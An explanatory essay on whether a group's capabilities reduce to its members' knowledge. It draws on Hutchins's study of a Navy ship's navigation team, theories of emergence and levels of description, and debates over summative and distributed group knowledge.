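# Can a Group's Capabilities Be Reduced to What Its Members Know? Ships, Companies and Emergence

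## What does it mean to say that a group can do what none of its members can?

A group-level capability is something a group can reliably do, whether or not any member could do it alone. An orchestra can perform a symphony and a hospital can run a transplant programme, though no single player or surgeon could. Philosophers ask whether such capabilities are anything more than what the members know and do, combined in the right way. Anthropologists and organisational researchers have arrived at the same question by watching groups at work.

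Two cases come up often. In one, a team brings a large ship into harbour. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins describes a day in November 1980 that he spent on the bridge of a US Navy ship coming in from the North Pacific to Seattle. He logged 61 engine and helm commands in the last 75 minutes, while a navigation team beside him kept working out the ship's position. The engine crew worked below the waterline, and a chief boiler technician told Hutchins that in 21 years on Navy ships he had never been on deck to see one enter or leave port.

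In the other case, a company makes a product that no employee could make alone. At a jet engine maker, for example, the metallurgist who knows how to cast a turbine blade and the programmer who writes the control software could not do each other's jobs, and neither knows which supplier's bearings have failed in service. The company still produces working engines.

### What the lone member lacks

A member may be unable to do what the group does because she lacks strength, time or the ability to be in two places, even if she has all the knowledge the task requires. Four people can carry a piano down a staircase that one person could not manage, though each of the four may know everything about the job. One clerk could add up a whole year's receipts given enough time, but several clerks can finish sooner. One person cannot turn two keys at opposite ends of a room at the same time, however well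 she understands the lock.

Now suppose that two business partners each know half the combination of a safe. Each lacks a fact that the other could supply by saying it aloud, and then either could open the safe alone. They could instead each dial one half while the other looks away, and the safe would open although no one person had ever known the whole combination.

The jet engine is a harder case because each employee lacks most of the method for making one. Telling them the rest would not be enough, because there is more to learn than one person could learn in a working life, and some of it is skill that people cannot put into words. Hutchins complained that his own field had wrongly studied what people can say about what they know and neglected skill.

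A group's ability raises a problem about knowledge only when its members individually lack a fact or method that the task requires. Each person carrying the piano knows everything the job requires. The work on the safe and the engine draws on knowledge that no one person has, so either the group has it in some sense, or the work gets done without anyone having it. Real cases combine different kinds of shortfall. A ship entering harbour needs more hands than one sailor has, and the boiler technician also knows things that the navigator does not.

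### Three clerks and four questions

A whole that can do what none of its parts can is not remarkable in itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002) notes in *Varieties of Emergence* that file cabinets and decks of cards have properties that none of their parts have. Anyone puzzled by the ship or the company must have something more specific in mind. There are at least four possibilities, which people often conflate.

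The dependence question is whether the members, their relations and their tools determine what the group can do. The attribution question is whether a group can know a fact or a method that none of its members knows. The prediction question is whether someone could work out the group's performance from facts about its members. The explanation question is whether a description of the group explains anything that a description of its members does not.

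An invented example shows that the answers can differ. Three clerks have to add up 300 receipts, and each clerk, working alone, makes a mistake in one of every ten batches of 100. A clerk who adds all 300 therefore gets the right total with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. On Monday each clerk adds the whole stack, and they compare grand totals at the end and accept any total that at least two of them share. If their mistakes are independent and two wrong totals never agree, the group is right whenever at least two clerks are right. The probability of that is 3(0.729)²(0.271) + (0.729)³, or about 82%.

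On Tuesday the same clerks do the same amount of adding, but they compare totals after every batch of 100 instead of at the end. For any one batch, at least two of them are right with probability 3(0.9)²(0.1) + (0.9)³ = 0.972. The probability that all three batches come out right is 0.972³, or about 92%, ignoring any errors in adding the three batch totals together.

On Tuesday the group consists only of three clerks, their pencils and a rule about when to compare, and together these determine the result. The clerks considered individually do not determine it, because they are the same on both days.

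Anyone who knows the rule and the rate of slips can predict the trio's 92% score. Someone who has only tested each clerk alone, and does not know the rule, cannot say whether the trio will score 82% or 92%. Hutchins's book makes the strong claim that groups, depending on their organisation, must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from the properties of the individuals. The clerks support this claim, but only because it assumes a predictor who knows the individuals and not the organisation. A predictor who knows both can work out the score, at least in this case. For other groups there may be no formula for the result, and an observer may have to work through the members' interactions one by one. Bedau uses this need to work through the interactions to define weak emergence in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*.

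To see the question of attribution, suppose that a manager, since retired, set up Tuesday's routine by printing a card for each clerk with instructions to add a batch, write the figure in the column, and circle any figure that appears twice. Whoever adds the three circled figures knows the total, so at least one member knows the group's result. But no clerk needs to understand that comparing by batch catches more slips than comparing at the end, or even that the cards amount to a checking routine. Philosophers disagree about whether the three clerks together know how to check a total when none of them does individually, and the arithmetic cannot settle the question.

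Tuesday goes better because a slip in one batch can no longer spoil the other two. This explanation doesn't mention any particular clerk, and it would hold for any three people who slip as often. A full record of who wrote which digit when would include everything that happened, but the reader would still have to work out why Tuesday goes better. Philosophers dispute whether we need the explanation based on the routine or merely find it convenient, partly because of Jaegwon Kim's argument that if the parts already do all the causing, the whole has none left to do.

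So one can consistently hold both that the trio is nothing beyond its members, their tools and their relations, and that no member knows its method.

### Two kinds of level

The phrase "the group level" is ambiguous. In one sense, a level is a scale at which parts form wholes, called a level of organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives the usual sequence, from atoms and cells up through organisms and groups to ecosystems. Person, team and company form a shorter sequence of the same sort.

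At other times a level is a way of describing the same system. List (2022), in *Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, defines a level of description as a system of concepts and categories through which one might describe or explain the world. One object can be described at several such levels, as a computer has both physical and computational properties. A clerk is part of the trio, whereas "three people with pencils" and "a checking routine" are two descriptions of the same trio. The difference matters because a better description need not introduce a new object. If "checking routine" explains Tuesday's score better than a log of pencil strokes does, that does not make the routine a fourth party alongside the three clerks.

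Physicists have long described a bottle of gas by its temperature, pressure and density rather than with an equation for every particle, and then tried to show that the large-scale and small-scale descriptions agree in principle. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr used the gas to introduce three levels of description for anything that processes information, whether a brain or a machine. He explained the levels with a supermarket cash register.

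The top level describes what the machine computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what people take to be a proper bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. Neither the order in which the goods reach the cashier nor paying for them in two piles should change the total. Returning an item for a refund should bring the spending on it back to zero. Marr notes that these conditions can be proved to define addition, so the top level can be described without mentioning numerals or wiring.

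The middle level is the procedure and the notation for the numbers it works on. A register typically uses Arabic numerals, adds the rightmost digits first and carries when a column passes nine. Roman numerals would need a different procedure, and a much clumsier one for multiplication. The bottom level is the procedure's physical form. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure that the register carries out with wires and transistors. Marr thought the three levels were only loosely connected, so that some facts need to be explained at one level and not at another.

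In this scheme, the clerks compute the same thing on both days, the sum of 300 receipts, and their physical form is the same, but their procedure differs. A single patient clerk could follow Tuesday's procedure by adding each batch three times and comparing the results. That clerk would then be related to the trio roughly as the child is to the register. Testing the clerks one by one measures the trio's physical components but misses the difference in procedure between the two days.

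Hutchins applied Marr's scheme to navigation. He found that one account of what navigators compute covers every known technical tradition, while modern Western and Micronesian navigators differ in their procedures and physical means. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares a single homing pigeon with a flock. Both must find their way home. The flock has more eyes and memories, as well as exchanges between birds, which a lone pigeon lacks. But the flock is also limited because one bird cannot apply its own brain directly to another bird's memories.

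Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a group can outperform an individual. It may solve a problem much as an individual would, but with more resources, or it may solve it in a way that no individual could. For instance, one animal in a group can keep watch while the others feed, but a lone animal cannot do both at once. Even so, the group's division of labor requires only the animals and an arrangement among them.

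### Supervenience, reduction and emergence

Philosophers put the dependence question more exactly in terms of supervenience. A set of properties A supervenes on a set B when there can be no difference in A without some difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must share the original's shapes and colours, because these supervene on the arrangement of the molecules, but it does not share the original's price.

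The answer then depends on what B includes. The trio's accuracy supervenes on the clerks together with their tools and their rule. It does not supervene on the accuracy of each clerk working alone, since the trio's accuracy changed between Monday and Tuesday while each clerk's own accuracy stayed the same. Craver, in *Parts and wholes*, makes the general point with an example from neuroscience. If someone rearranged the cells of a hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, into a portrait bust, their mass would stay the same but they would lose the capacity to process information.

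Reduction requires more than supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) broadly defines it as deducing or explaining the properties, concepts, explanations or methods of one domain from those of another, usually a lower-level one. In List's more precise version, one language reduces to another when every sentence of the first can be translated into an equivalent sentence of the second in a way that preserves the logical relations between sentences. Reducing talk of companies in this sense would require a sentence about employees, tools and dealings that is equivalent to "this company can build jet engines", and likewise for every other sentence about companies.

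Philosophers agree that reduction requires supervenience but disagree about whether supervenience is enough, and the answer depends largely on how demanding a notion of reduction they start with. In metals, a law of physics ties electrical conductivity to thermal conductivity, so neither can differ without the other. Each supervenes on the other, but neither entails the other, because the tie holds only given that law. The claim that a group's capability reduces to its members' *knowledge* is more demanding still than the claim that it reduces to members, relations and tools, because it leaves the relations and tools out of B, except so far as the members know about them.

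"Emergence" is the common name for whatever a reduction fails to explain. George Henry Lewes gave the word its philosophical use in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875). He called a planet's orbit a resultant because a student can trace it to its component motions. He called water an emergent because it is unlike oxygen and hydrogen, and nobody could trace the steps by which they produced it. Lewes hoped that a mathematical formula would someday express those steps, so he used the term partly because they were still unknown.

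The British emergentists of the 1920s made a stronger claim. Lloyd Morgan, in *Emergence* (1921), accepted that a chemist could predict the weight of carbon bisulphide before any had ever formed, by adding the weights of its components, but held that no one could predict some of its other properties without having observed an instance. C. D. Broad went further, arguing that nobody could deduce an emergent property, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* treats his 1925 book as the most developed statement of British emergentism. Quantum chemistry and molecular biology soon eroded the boundaries between sciences on which this view depended.

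The physicist P. W. Anderson revived the idea of emergence without the metaphysics in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and rebuild the rest of science. He noted that physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity some thirty years before they managed to explain it. In his view, higher-level phenomena depend on the basic laws but cannot, in practice, be predicted from them.

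Philosophers now distinguish two kinds of emergence that the older writers tended to mix. A property of a whole is strongly emergent if it does not follow, even in principle, from the parts and their interactions. It is weakly emergent if it does follow, but can be derived only by working through those interactions step by step. The standard illustration of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Shapes called gliders form and travel across the grid. Few people would guess this from the rules, but anyone who applies them step by step will get the gliders.

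Chalmers defines weak emergence more loosely, as whatever is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts, so whether a property counts as emergent depends partly on the observer. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives the example of red and green paint. Hardly anyone is surprised that they mix to a dull brown, though a physicist would not find it trivial to trace that color to quantum interactions. Bedau's definition avoids this difficulty because it depends on how the property can be derived.

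Few people who study groups need the concept of strong emergence. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of it, and that a being with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce the facts of economics from the physical facts and the facts about consciousness. Bedau finds no evidence that strong emergence plays any role in present-day science. If they are right, an engine maker's capability is not strongly emergent, and the useful question is whether it is weakly emergent or closer to a sum of what its members can do.

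## How does a ship's navigation team work, and where is its knowledge?

Hutchins went back to sea in the summer of 1984, this time to study the navigation team. He was a civilian psychologist at a Navy research centre in San Diego, where he was free to choose his subject, and he had navigated racing yachts. He recalls that he meant to study how individuals think at work, and saw only after his first period at sea how much the crew divided the thinking among themselves. The ship he describes most fully, under the invented name *Palau*, carried helicopters for amphibious landings. He watched its crew take it through San Diego harbour, and the dialogue in his book comes from his recordings of their talk.

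Whenever a Navy ship is neither moored nor at anchor, someone aboard keeps a plot of where it has been and where it is going. Close to land, the crew works out a new position, or fix, about every three minutes, a routine Hutchins calls the fix cycle. Charles Bazerman, in Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* (1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, puts the team at up to ten people. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, counts about five in the core work of sighting landmarks, writing down their directions and drawing the results on a chart.

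### One fix, step by step

In this example, the chart is marked off in nautical miles (about 2,000 yards each) east and north of its lower left corner. It shows a lighthouse at (2,4), a water tower at (5,1) and a radio mast at (5,4). The ship is at (2,1), heading north, but nobody aboard knows its position yet.

The people at the chart table first choose landmarks that a sailor on deck can pick out by eye and that lie in well-separated directions. When two lines of position cross at a narrow angle, a small misreading causes a large error in the ship's position. To choose well, they need to know the chart and roughly where the ship will be at the next fix. The sailors who sight the landmarks need to know only what each one looks like.

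Two bearing takers stand on the wings of the bridge, one on each side of the ship. At a signal they look through alidades, telescopic sights that show a landmark against a scale driven by the ship's gyrocompass. Each reads off the landmark's bearing, its direction in degrees clockwise from north. The lighthouse bears 000, the water tower 090 and the mast 045. Seifert and Hutchins observe in *Learning from Error* that such a number may be only three digits on a scale to the bearing taker, who does not have to picture it as a direction.

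The bearing takers report their bearings over a telephone circuit. The bearing recorder writes them in a log and reads them aloud to the plotter, who stands beside him. The recorder knows which bearing belongs to which landmark, but he doesn't need to see the landmarks or know where the lines will fall on the chart.

The plotter turns the numbers back into directions. He sets each bearing on a protractor with a long arm, which the sailors call a hoey, lays the arm across the landmark on the chart and draws a pencil line along it. The ship must be somewhere on that line. If the lighthouse is due north, the ship is on the line running south from it, 2 miles east of the chart's corner. If the water tower is due east, the ship is on the line running west from it, 1 mile north of the corner. These two lines cross at (2,1), and the third line, running southwest from the mast, passes through the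 same point.

Two lines are enough to give a position, but the plotter draws a third to check for errors, because any two lines that aren't parallel cross somewhere, even if the bearings were misread. Suppose the bearing taker misreads the mast's bearing as 048. The third line now cuts the first at (2, 1.30) and the second at (1.67, 1), and the three lines enclose a right-angled triangle with legs of about 0.3 miles, or some 600 yards. The plotter can see at once that something is wrong, but not which line is at fault, because an error of about six degrees in the first or second bearing would have left the same triangle.

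The depth of the water may help him decide. While the bearings come in, another sailor records the depth under the ship from the fathometer. If the chart shows shallow water at one corner of the triangle and deep water at another, the reading makes one of them the more likely position. The crew also compares the visual fix with radar and other instruments from time to time.

Finally the plotter projects where the ship will be at the next fix. He needs its speed for this, which navigators find with a shortcut called the three-minute rule. Three minutes are a twentieth of an hour and 100 yards are a twentieth of a nautical mile, so a ship's speed in knots is the number of hundreds of yards it covers in three minutes. If the last fix was at (2, 0.25), the ship has since covered 0.75 miles, or 1,500 yards, and is making 15 knots. If it holds its course, it will be at (2, 1.75) in another three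 minutes, and from there the water tower should bear about 104 and the mast 053. The plotter finds the speed without arithmetic by spanning the distance with a pair of dividers, moving them to the chart's yard scale and ignoring the last two zeros. In *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (2010), Hutchins remarks that almost every ship's navigator can use the rule but few know why it works.

So the team relies on some knowledge that nobody on the bridge has in their head. Whoever worked out the three-minute rule understood it, but people can now use it with only the dividers and the habit. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of a 1990 chapter by Hutchins, reports his view that such tools replace a hard problem with one whose answer the user can simply see, rather than amplifying anyone's mental powers.

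Hutchins describes the whole cycle as information about the ship's direction from known landmarks passing from one medium to the next: a view through a sight, a spoken number, a line in a log, a pencil mark. In a passage that Blomberg quotes, he writes, "Each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it", and adds that in the right order these steps compute the ship's position. Bazerman stresses that no one is aware of everything going on at any moment, which is a point about attention. The senior members may well have done every job on the team and could explain each step, but while the cycle is running they can't see what another member sees through his sight.

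### How the team catches its own errors

Seifert and Hutchins watched navigation teams on several ships, recording audio on two and audio and video on a third. Every team did its job satisfactorily, and an observer who saw only the final positions would not have suspected many mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in the recordings, but they also found that the teams detected and corrected virtually all the errors. Their paper gives no counts. Errors that nobody aboard noticed would also have been harder for the observers to find, although they could replay the tapes and one of them was an experienced navigator.

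To catch someone else's mistake, a person needs access to the behaviour or some sign of it, knowledge of what the right result would look like, and attention to spare. Seifert and Hutchins add perspective to this list, because people who use the same number for different purposes notice different errors in it. If a bearing taker says "140" instead of "104", nothing in his own task makes the number look odd. But the plotter expects the water tower to be to the ship's right and slightly behind, and 140 would put it much further toward the stern.

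The triangle lets the plotter detect errors made two steps earlier, and the jobs he has already done help him interpret them. Sailors on these teams start with the simplest jobs, such as reading a sight, and move on to recording and then plotting as they gain experience. The data pass through these jobs in the same order, so a plotter who receives a bad bearing has usually taken bearings himself and can guess what mistakes a bearing taker is likely to make. Seifert and Hutchins point out that cooperative work does not have to be organized this way, and that nobody seems to have planned this arrangement.

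Seifert and Hutchins give an example of an error in reasoning rather than in a reading. At noon a ship was directly west of a harbour, and someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. The novice measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four of those lengths from the harbour. A more experienced quartermaster, as the Navy calls its navigation specialists, saw the mark and told him that the ship could not go that far. If the ship was an hour's run from the harbour, it would take three more hours to reach the mark and four to come back, arriving at 1900. The right method is to take the four hours available, subtract the hour needed to return from the present position, and spend half of the remaining three going west. The ship turns back at 1330. The quartermaster could see that the novice had solved a different, familiar problem by mistake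 ("how far can we go in four hours?"), and Seifert and Hutchins argue that this makes it possible to give a correction the novice can learn from.

Much of the error-catching depends on people noticing work that is not formally theirs. Each member seemed to take responsibility for any part of the process he could help with. According to AcaWiki's summary, the real division of labour looked very little like the official one. The summary uses Hutchins's term "horizon of observation" for the part of the others' work that a member can see or hear. On some ships a qualified navigator serves as evaluator, watching the others do the computing but doing none himself.

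These ways of catching errors have drawbacks. An evaluator who only watches leaves one fewer person to do the work, and may catch an error later than someone taking part in it would. Listening to the next person's work is distracting, and Hutchins's computer simulations led him to conclude that more communication is not always better. When the work speeds up, people make more mistakes and have less attention left for noticing other people's. Seifert and Hutchins say they know of no way to quantify these trade-offs.

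The overlap also complicates the picture of the team as specialists who each hold one piece. If every member knew only his own step, the plotter would still see a large triangle, because the geometry does not depend on his past career, but he would have less idea what had caused it. The team is reliable partly because several people know the same thing, and that part of its reliability fits the view that the group's abilities are built out of what its members know.

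### One navigator in open water

For most of a voyage, one person does all the navigating. Hutchins (1993) explains in *Learning to navigate* that a team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port, or sails in other waters where it has little room to manoeuvre, because the computation may then be too much for one person. Merchant crews often manage with fewer people even close to land. *The American Practical Navigator*, the standard American manual, notes that a civilian navigator must often take and plot the bearings himself, marking them straight onto the chart instead of having someone write them in a book.

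So one trained person with a chart and some tools can know the whole method of fixing a position. The third line can still reveal an error when he works alone. If he misreads 045 as 048, the lines form a triangle, just as they do for a team. Near land he runs out of time, because every three minutes he would have to visit both sides of the bridge, plot three lines, check the depth and project the course. A ship at 15 knots moves three quarters of a mile in that interval. He also has nobody to notice what he overlooks.

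This makes the ordinary harbour team less like the jet engine maker, whose employees could not learn one another's jobs in a working life, and more like several clerks who finish a stack of receipts sooner than one could. A navigator working alone would mostly be short of hands, eyes and time. The plotter knows where the ship is as soon as he has drawn the lines, and whether the crew as a whole also knows it is a separate philosophical question. Hutchins's larger claim is that groups must have cognitive properties nobody could predict from the individuals. The fact that a group can do quickly what each senior member can do slowly gives that claim rather little support.

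Even the lone navigator depends on many people who are not aboard. Bruno Latour, a sociologist of science who reviewed the book in the same symposium, complains that Hutchins sometimes treats the landmarks as if they were simply there. Engineers and cartographers placed many of them so that sailors could match them to a chart. A full list of the people whose knowledge brings a ship into harbour would include them and everyone who measured the channel's depth. If that is right, the chart is better evidence than the crew that nobody knows everything the task requires.

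### The gyrocompass fails

The best evidence for something more unusual comes from an equipment failure. Hutchins was filming on the bridge of a large ship as it entered a narrow channel when its main gyrocompass stopped working. The bearing takers could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, called a relative bearing, but their sights no longer showed the landmark's true bearing, its direction measured from true north. The crew now had to calculate each true bearing, using the magnetic compass to find which way the ship was pointing.

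A magnetic compass needs two corrections. Variation is the angle between true north and the direction of the earth's magnetic field, and it depends on where the ship is. Deviation comes from the magnetic surroundings of the compass on the ship itself. It changes with the ship's heading, and sailors measure it in advance and post the results on a card near the compass. The true bearing is then

TB = C + D + V + RB,

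where C is the heading shown by the compass, D the deviation, V the variation and RB the relative bearing of the landmark.

Suppose the compass reads 215, the deviation on that heading is 3 degrees, the variation is 14 degrees, and three landmarks have relative bearings of 030, 095 and 310. Someone who works out each landmark's true bearing separately adds 215 + 3 + 14 + 030 to get 262, 215 + 3 + 14 + 095 to get 327, and 215 + 3 + 14 + 310 to get 542, which is 182 after subtracting 360. Each bearing takes three additions, so the fix takes nine.

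The first three terms are the same each time. Adding them once gives 232, the ship's true heading, and adding each relative bearing to that gives the same three answers. A fix now takes five additions, two for the heading and three for the landmarks. With a fix every three minutes, that is 100 additions an hour instead of 180. The work is also easier to share, because one person can work out the heading while another handles the landmarks, and only one number has to pass between them at each fix.

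Adding the numbers in a different order gives the same answer but loses this advantage. The order greatly affects who can help whom. A crew member who starts by adding the variation to a relative bearing gets 044 for the first landmark, which is not the direction of anything, and has to repeat the addition for the next landmark.

The crew started with neither the efficient arrangement nor the right formula. According to Hutchins, they tried various ways of computing C + V + RB while plotting 38 lines of position, enough for a dozen fixes, and left out the deviation every time. Grouping the terms saves two additions per fix without the deviation and four with it, so correcting the formula may have made the efficient arrangement more attractive.

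The team was good at catching errors but took a long time to find this one. A missing deviation shifts every bearing by the same amount, and the triangle is less reliable for detecting that kind of error. In the example with the lighthouse, the tower and the mast, subtracting three degrees from each correct bearing still gives lines that meet at a single point, about (2.17, 0.85). The plotter sees what looks like a perfect fix, but it is more than 400 yards from the ship. The lines still meet because the ship and the three landmarks are the corners of a square and so lie on one circle. An equal error in all three bearings leaves the angles between the lines unchanged and moves the crossing point around that circle.

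The error does show with other landmarks. Suppose a chimney at (−1, −2), southwest of the ship on a true bearing of 225 degrees, replaces the mast. An error of three degrees in every bearing then produces a triangle with two sides of about 0.63 miles, twice the size of the triangle from a single misreading. Adding three degrees to every bearing closes the triangle. Having several people look at the same chart helps less here than it did with a misread sight, because they all use the same incomplete formula.

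### Who found the missing term?

On the day, the triangles grew until the plotter began to swear at them. He checked the lines and tested at least one possible source of error for each, without success. Then he tried lines that might make the triangle smaller. He laid the hoey across the first landmark and swung it a little clockwise, and did the same with the second. He said the third bearing, 120, aloud and started to set the arm to it, then drew in his breath sharply and stopped.

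He went to the deviation card by the magnetic compass and came back saying "add three to everything". The bearing recorder asked whether this was because they were taking relative bearings. The plotter said no, it was because of the ship's southwest heading. When he replotted the three lines with three degrees added to each, the triangle was small.

Hutchins thinks that the plotter's hand movements helped him see the answer. Turning a hoey slightly clockwise also gives a slightly larger number, so after feeling two lines improve with a clockwise turn, the plotter was ready to see 120 as a bit too low. Hutchins marks parts of this account as speculation, and it rests on one man's movements over a few seconds. It is clearer that one person, the plotter, had the insight, and that he had it before the recorder, whose question shows that he did not yet understand the reason for the change.

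The plotter did not learn a new fact about navigation. Hutchins admits in a note that "remembered" would be a possible word for what happened, because all navigators already know about deviation. The number 3 was probably in nobody's memory, but it was on the card, where someone had recorded it after an earlier measurement. The plotter knew that such a correction existed and where to look it up. A list of the team's knowledge would therefore have to include both the card, which held the figure needed to correct the fix, and the plotter, who had a reason to read it.

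### Did the organisation find the solution first?

Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, reports that during the incident the team searched rather chaotically among different ways of doing the sums and sharing them out, then settled into a stable new arrangement. In retrospect, he judges it the sort of solution one would hope a designer would produce. Some parts of the response seemed to come from conscious reflection, but he argues that the division of the mental work came about without it, as individuals adapted to what each saw as the demands of his own task. He concludes that the solution was "clearly discovered by the organization itself" before any of the participants discovered it.

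Here is an invented example of how this could happen. The plotter starts by doing all the sums himself and falls behind, so he asks the recorder to do some of the adding. The recorder works out the heading for the first landmark. When the second relative bearing comes in, he still has the heading written down, so he adds the bearing to it instead of starting again from the compass. The plotter notices that bearings now reach him ready to draw, and he stops checking the compass. Each man has done whatever made his own work easier at that moment. The crew now adds the common terms once per fix, which takes five additions instead of nine, though nobody has compared the two methods.

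If something like this happened, the organisation did nothing beyond what these two people did. A path forms across a lawn in much the same way, as one walker after another takes a short cut, without any overall plan. Hutchins would probably accept most of this, since he too says that the arrangement came from individuals adapting locally. The disagreement is over the word "discovered". His claim that the organisation discovered a solution is true, and not very mysterious, if it means only that the members started to work in accordance with one. But if discovering a solution includes recognising it as one, it seems more accurate to say that a good arrangement came into use and that somebody may have noticed later.

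Either way, the episode adds something to the case of the three clerks, whose checking routine came from a manager who understood it and printed it on cards. On the bridge, if Hutchins is right, a useful procedure took hold without anyone having it in mind as a plan. This counts against the idea that some member must first know a method for whatever the group can do. But members, their tools and their dealings with one another could still fix what the group can do, since the individual adjustments that produced the procedure involved only these.

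The evidence for the stronger claim, that the crew reached the efficient arrangement without reflecting on it, is weaker than the word "clearly" suggests. Hutchins infers this from good recordings of what the crew said and did, but a sailor who silently thought "I'll keep the heading and just add to it" would sound the same on tape as one who never thought about it. The idea may also have come from training. Navigators learn to turn a compass heading into a true heading by applying deviation and then variation, which is the same sum that the crew does once per fix in the efficient arrangement. Members of the crew may have fallen back on this practised method, even though they forgot one of the two corrections for 38 lines.

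The accident is also a single case, involving one crew on one day and described by one observer, so it cannot show how often teams improvise well without thinking about it. Local adjustments can just as well settle into a clumsy arrangement as into a good one. Hutchins's account of the routine work has some outside support. In a thread called *The Technology of Team Navigation* on a forum for professional mariners, a contributor says that the account matches the bridges of US Navy ships from 1972 to 1987, and adds that a second team plots the ship's position by radar at the same time as a backup. For the accident there is only Hutchins's account, and he has changed his mind about part of it. In 2010 he wrote that his 1995 book had failed to explain how the crew found the missing term. His new explanation came from paying attention to the plotter's body, so on that point he moved from the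 team's computations towards one individual and his tools.

Critics have also asked what is gained by describing a group as thinking. Hutchins attributes memory, perception and confirmation bias to the navigation team, and Blomberg notes that he denies speaking in metaphors. The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, whom Blomberg discusses, would call the team's work naturally occurring computation and keep the word "cognition" for what brains do. The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts that such a team may compute but doesn't think that calling it a cognitive system explains anything more. Button (1997), in *Book Review*, admires the fieldwork but argues that the description of the navigators' work would be just as convincing without the cognitive vocabulary.

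His test works well on the gyrocompass incident. Without the sentence about the organisation's discovery, the account still includes the failed instrument, the 38 lines drawn with a term missing, the plotter who remembered the deviation card, and the crew that ended up dividing up the calculations in a way that, as far as Hutchins could tell, nobody had proposed.

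## Can a group know a fact that none of its members knows?

Once the plotter on the *Palau* has told others the ship's position, most people would say that the crew knows it, much as they might ask what the FBI knew before the attacks of September 2001. Saying that the crew knows the position may only be shorthand for saying that some members do, or it could be true even if no member did.

### The summative view

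In 1975 the philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that statements about a group's mental states are always about its members. He thought, for example, that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions means that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them. The simplest form of summativism applies this view to knowledge, holding that a group knows a fact if and only if all or most of its members know it.

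Judging whether a group knows a fact by counting the members who know it gives the wrong answer in some ordinary cases. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (Kallestrup, 2022) repairs this view in three ways before rejecting it. First, a government can know something because a few cabinet ministers know it, even if most of its civil servants do not, so the members who count are the "operative" ones, those with authority to decide. Second, the operative members must also know that the others know the fact. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert described a group whose members all know a fact but hide it from one another for fear of ridicule, which leaves the group unable to do anything with it. Third, members must know the fact in their role as members of that group. Kallestrup imagines seven students who make up both a Library Committee and a Squash Club. All seven know that the library is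 short of textbooks, but it would be odd to say that the Squash Club knows this.

Kallestrup (2025), in *Knowledge-Qua in Groups*, defends this last repair at length against cases in which the members know something and their group seems not to. The repair does not help with cases in which the group knows something and no member does. Every version of summativism requires at least one member who knows, so a single clear example of such a case would refute them all.

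### A password in two parts

Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, proposes an example of a group that knows a fact none of its members knows. Mrs Smith, the founder of a lemonade company, protects its secret recipe with a password that has one character for each employee. She tells the first employee the first character. She tells the second employee only what the second character is if the first is a certain character, and so on for the remaining employees.

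Let A be the statement that the first character is 7 and B the statement that the second is 3. Suppose there are two employees, Ann and Ben. Ann learns A, Ben learns that A implies B, and neither knows B. If Mrs Smith had instead given each of them one character, like the partners who each know half the combination of a safe, Ben would know B, and a summativist could say that the group knows B because Ben does.

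Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge, calls what the pair has distributed knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a statement if the statement is true in every possible world consistent with the members' combined knowledge. The pair's case involves four possible worlds.

| Possible world | Ann, who knows A | Ben, who knows that A implies B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
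| A true, B true | open | open | open |
| A true, B false | open | excluded | excluded |
| A false, B true | excluded | open | excluded |
| A false, B false | excluded | open | excluded |

Two worlds are possible given what Ann knows. B is true in one and false in the other, so she does not know B. Three worlds are possible given what Ben knows, and B is false in the last of them, so he does not know B either. Only the top world is possible given what both of them know, and B is true there, so the pair has distributed knowledge of B.

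The calculation uses only what Ann and Ben each know. Any other pair with the same two pieces of information would have the same distributed knowledge, so the members' information determines the result, even though neither of them knows it. In this straightforward sense, a group can know something that none of its members knows.

This is a thin sense of group knowledge, however, because the table would look the same if Ann and Ben lived on different continents and had never heard of each other. Distributed knowledge is what members could work out by pooling their information and reasoning perfectly, whether or not they ever do. A group whose members know the axioms of arithmetic has distributed knowledge of everything that follows from them, including theorems nobody will ever prove.

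Koscholke believes that the employees know the password in a fuller sense. He imagines passing written questions into a closed room and getting the same answers from the group as from one person who knows the password. He adds that the employees could reasonably act on the password to reveal the recipe, and that Mrs Smith would naturally say she wanted the whole group, but no smaller part of it, to know the password. The closed-room example gives his view little support because, unless Ben takes a chance on his 3, Ann has to tell him the first character before the pair can answer, and from then on Ben knows B. A summativist can say that the group learned the password when Ben did. What Mrs Smith would say is better evidence, but it is evidence about how people use the word "know". Koscholke does not consider any of these arguments conclusive.

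### What a committee accepts

Gilbert holds that a group believes something when its members jointly commit themselves to accept it as a body, whether or not they hold different pieces of information. Each of them then has to speak and act accordingly as a member, provided that the others do. For example, an appointment committee may settle on a candidate who was nobody's first choice, so that no member privately shares the committee's view of who is best.

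In *Group Knowledge and Epistemic Defeat*, Carter gives an example about knowledge as well as belief. A seller says a Japanese pot dates from about AD 300. Three experts in dating pottery pool their evidence and conclude that it dates from about 14,000 BC. All three are creationists who privately believe the earth is less than 6,000 years old. If people know only what they believe, none of the three knows the pot's age, yet the group seems to know it.

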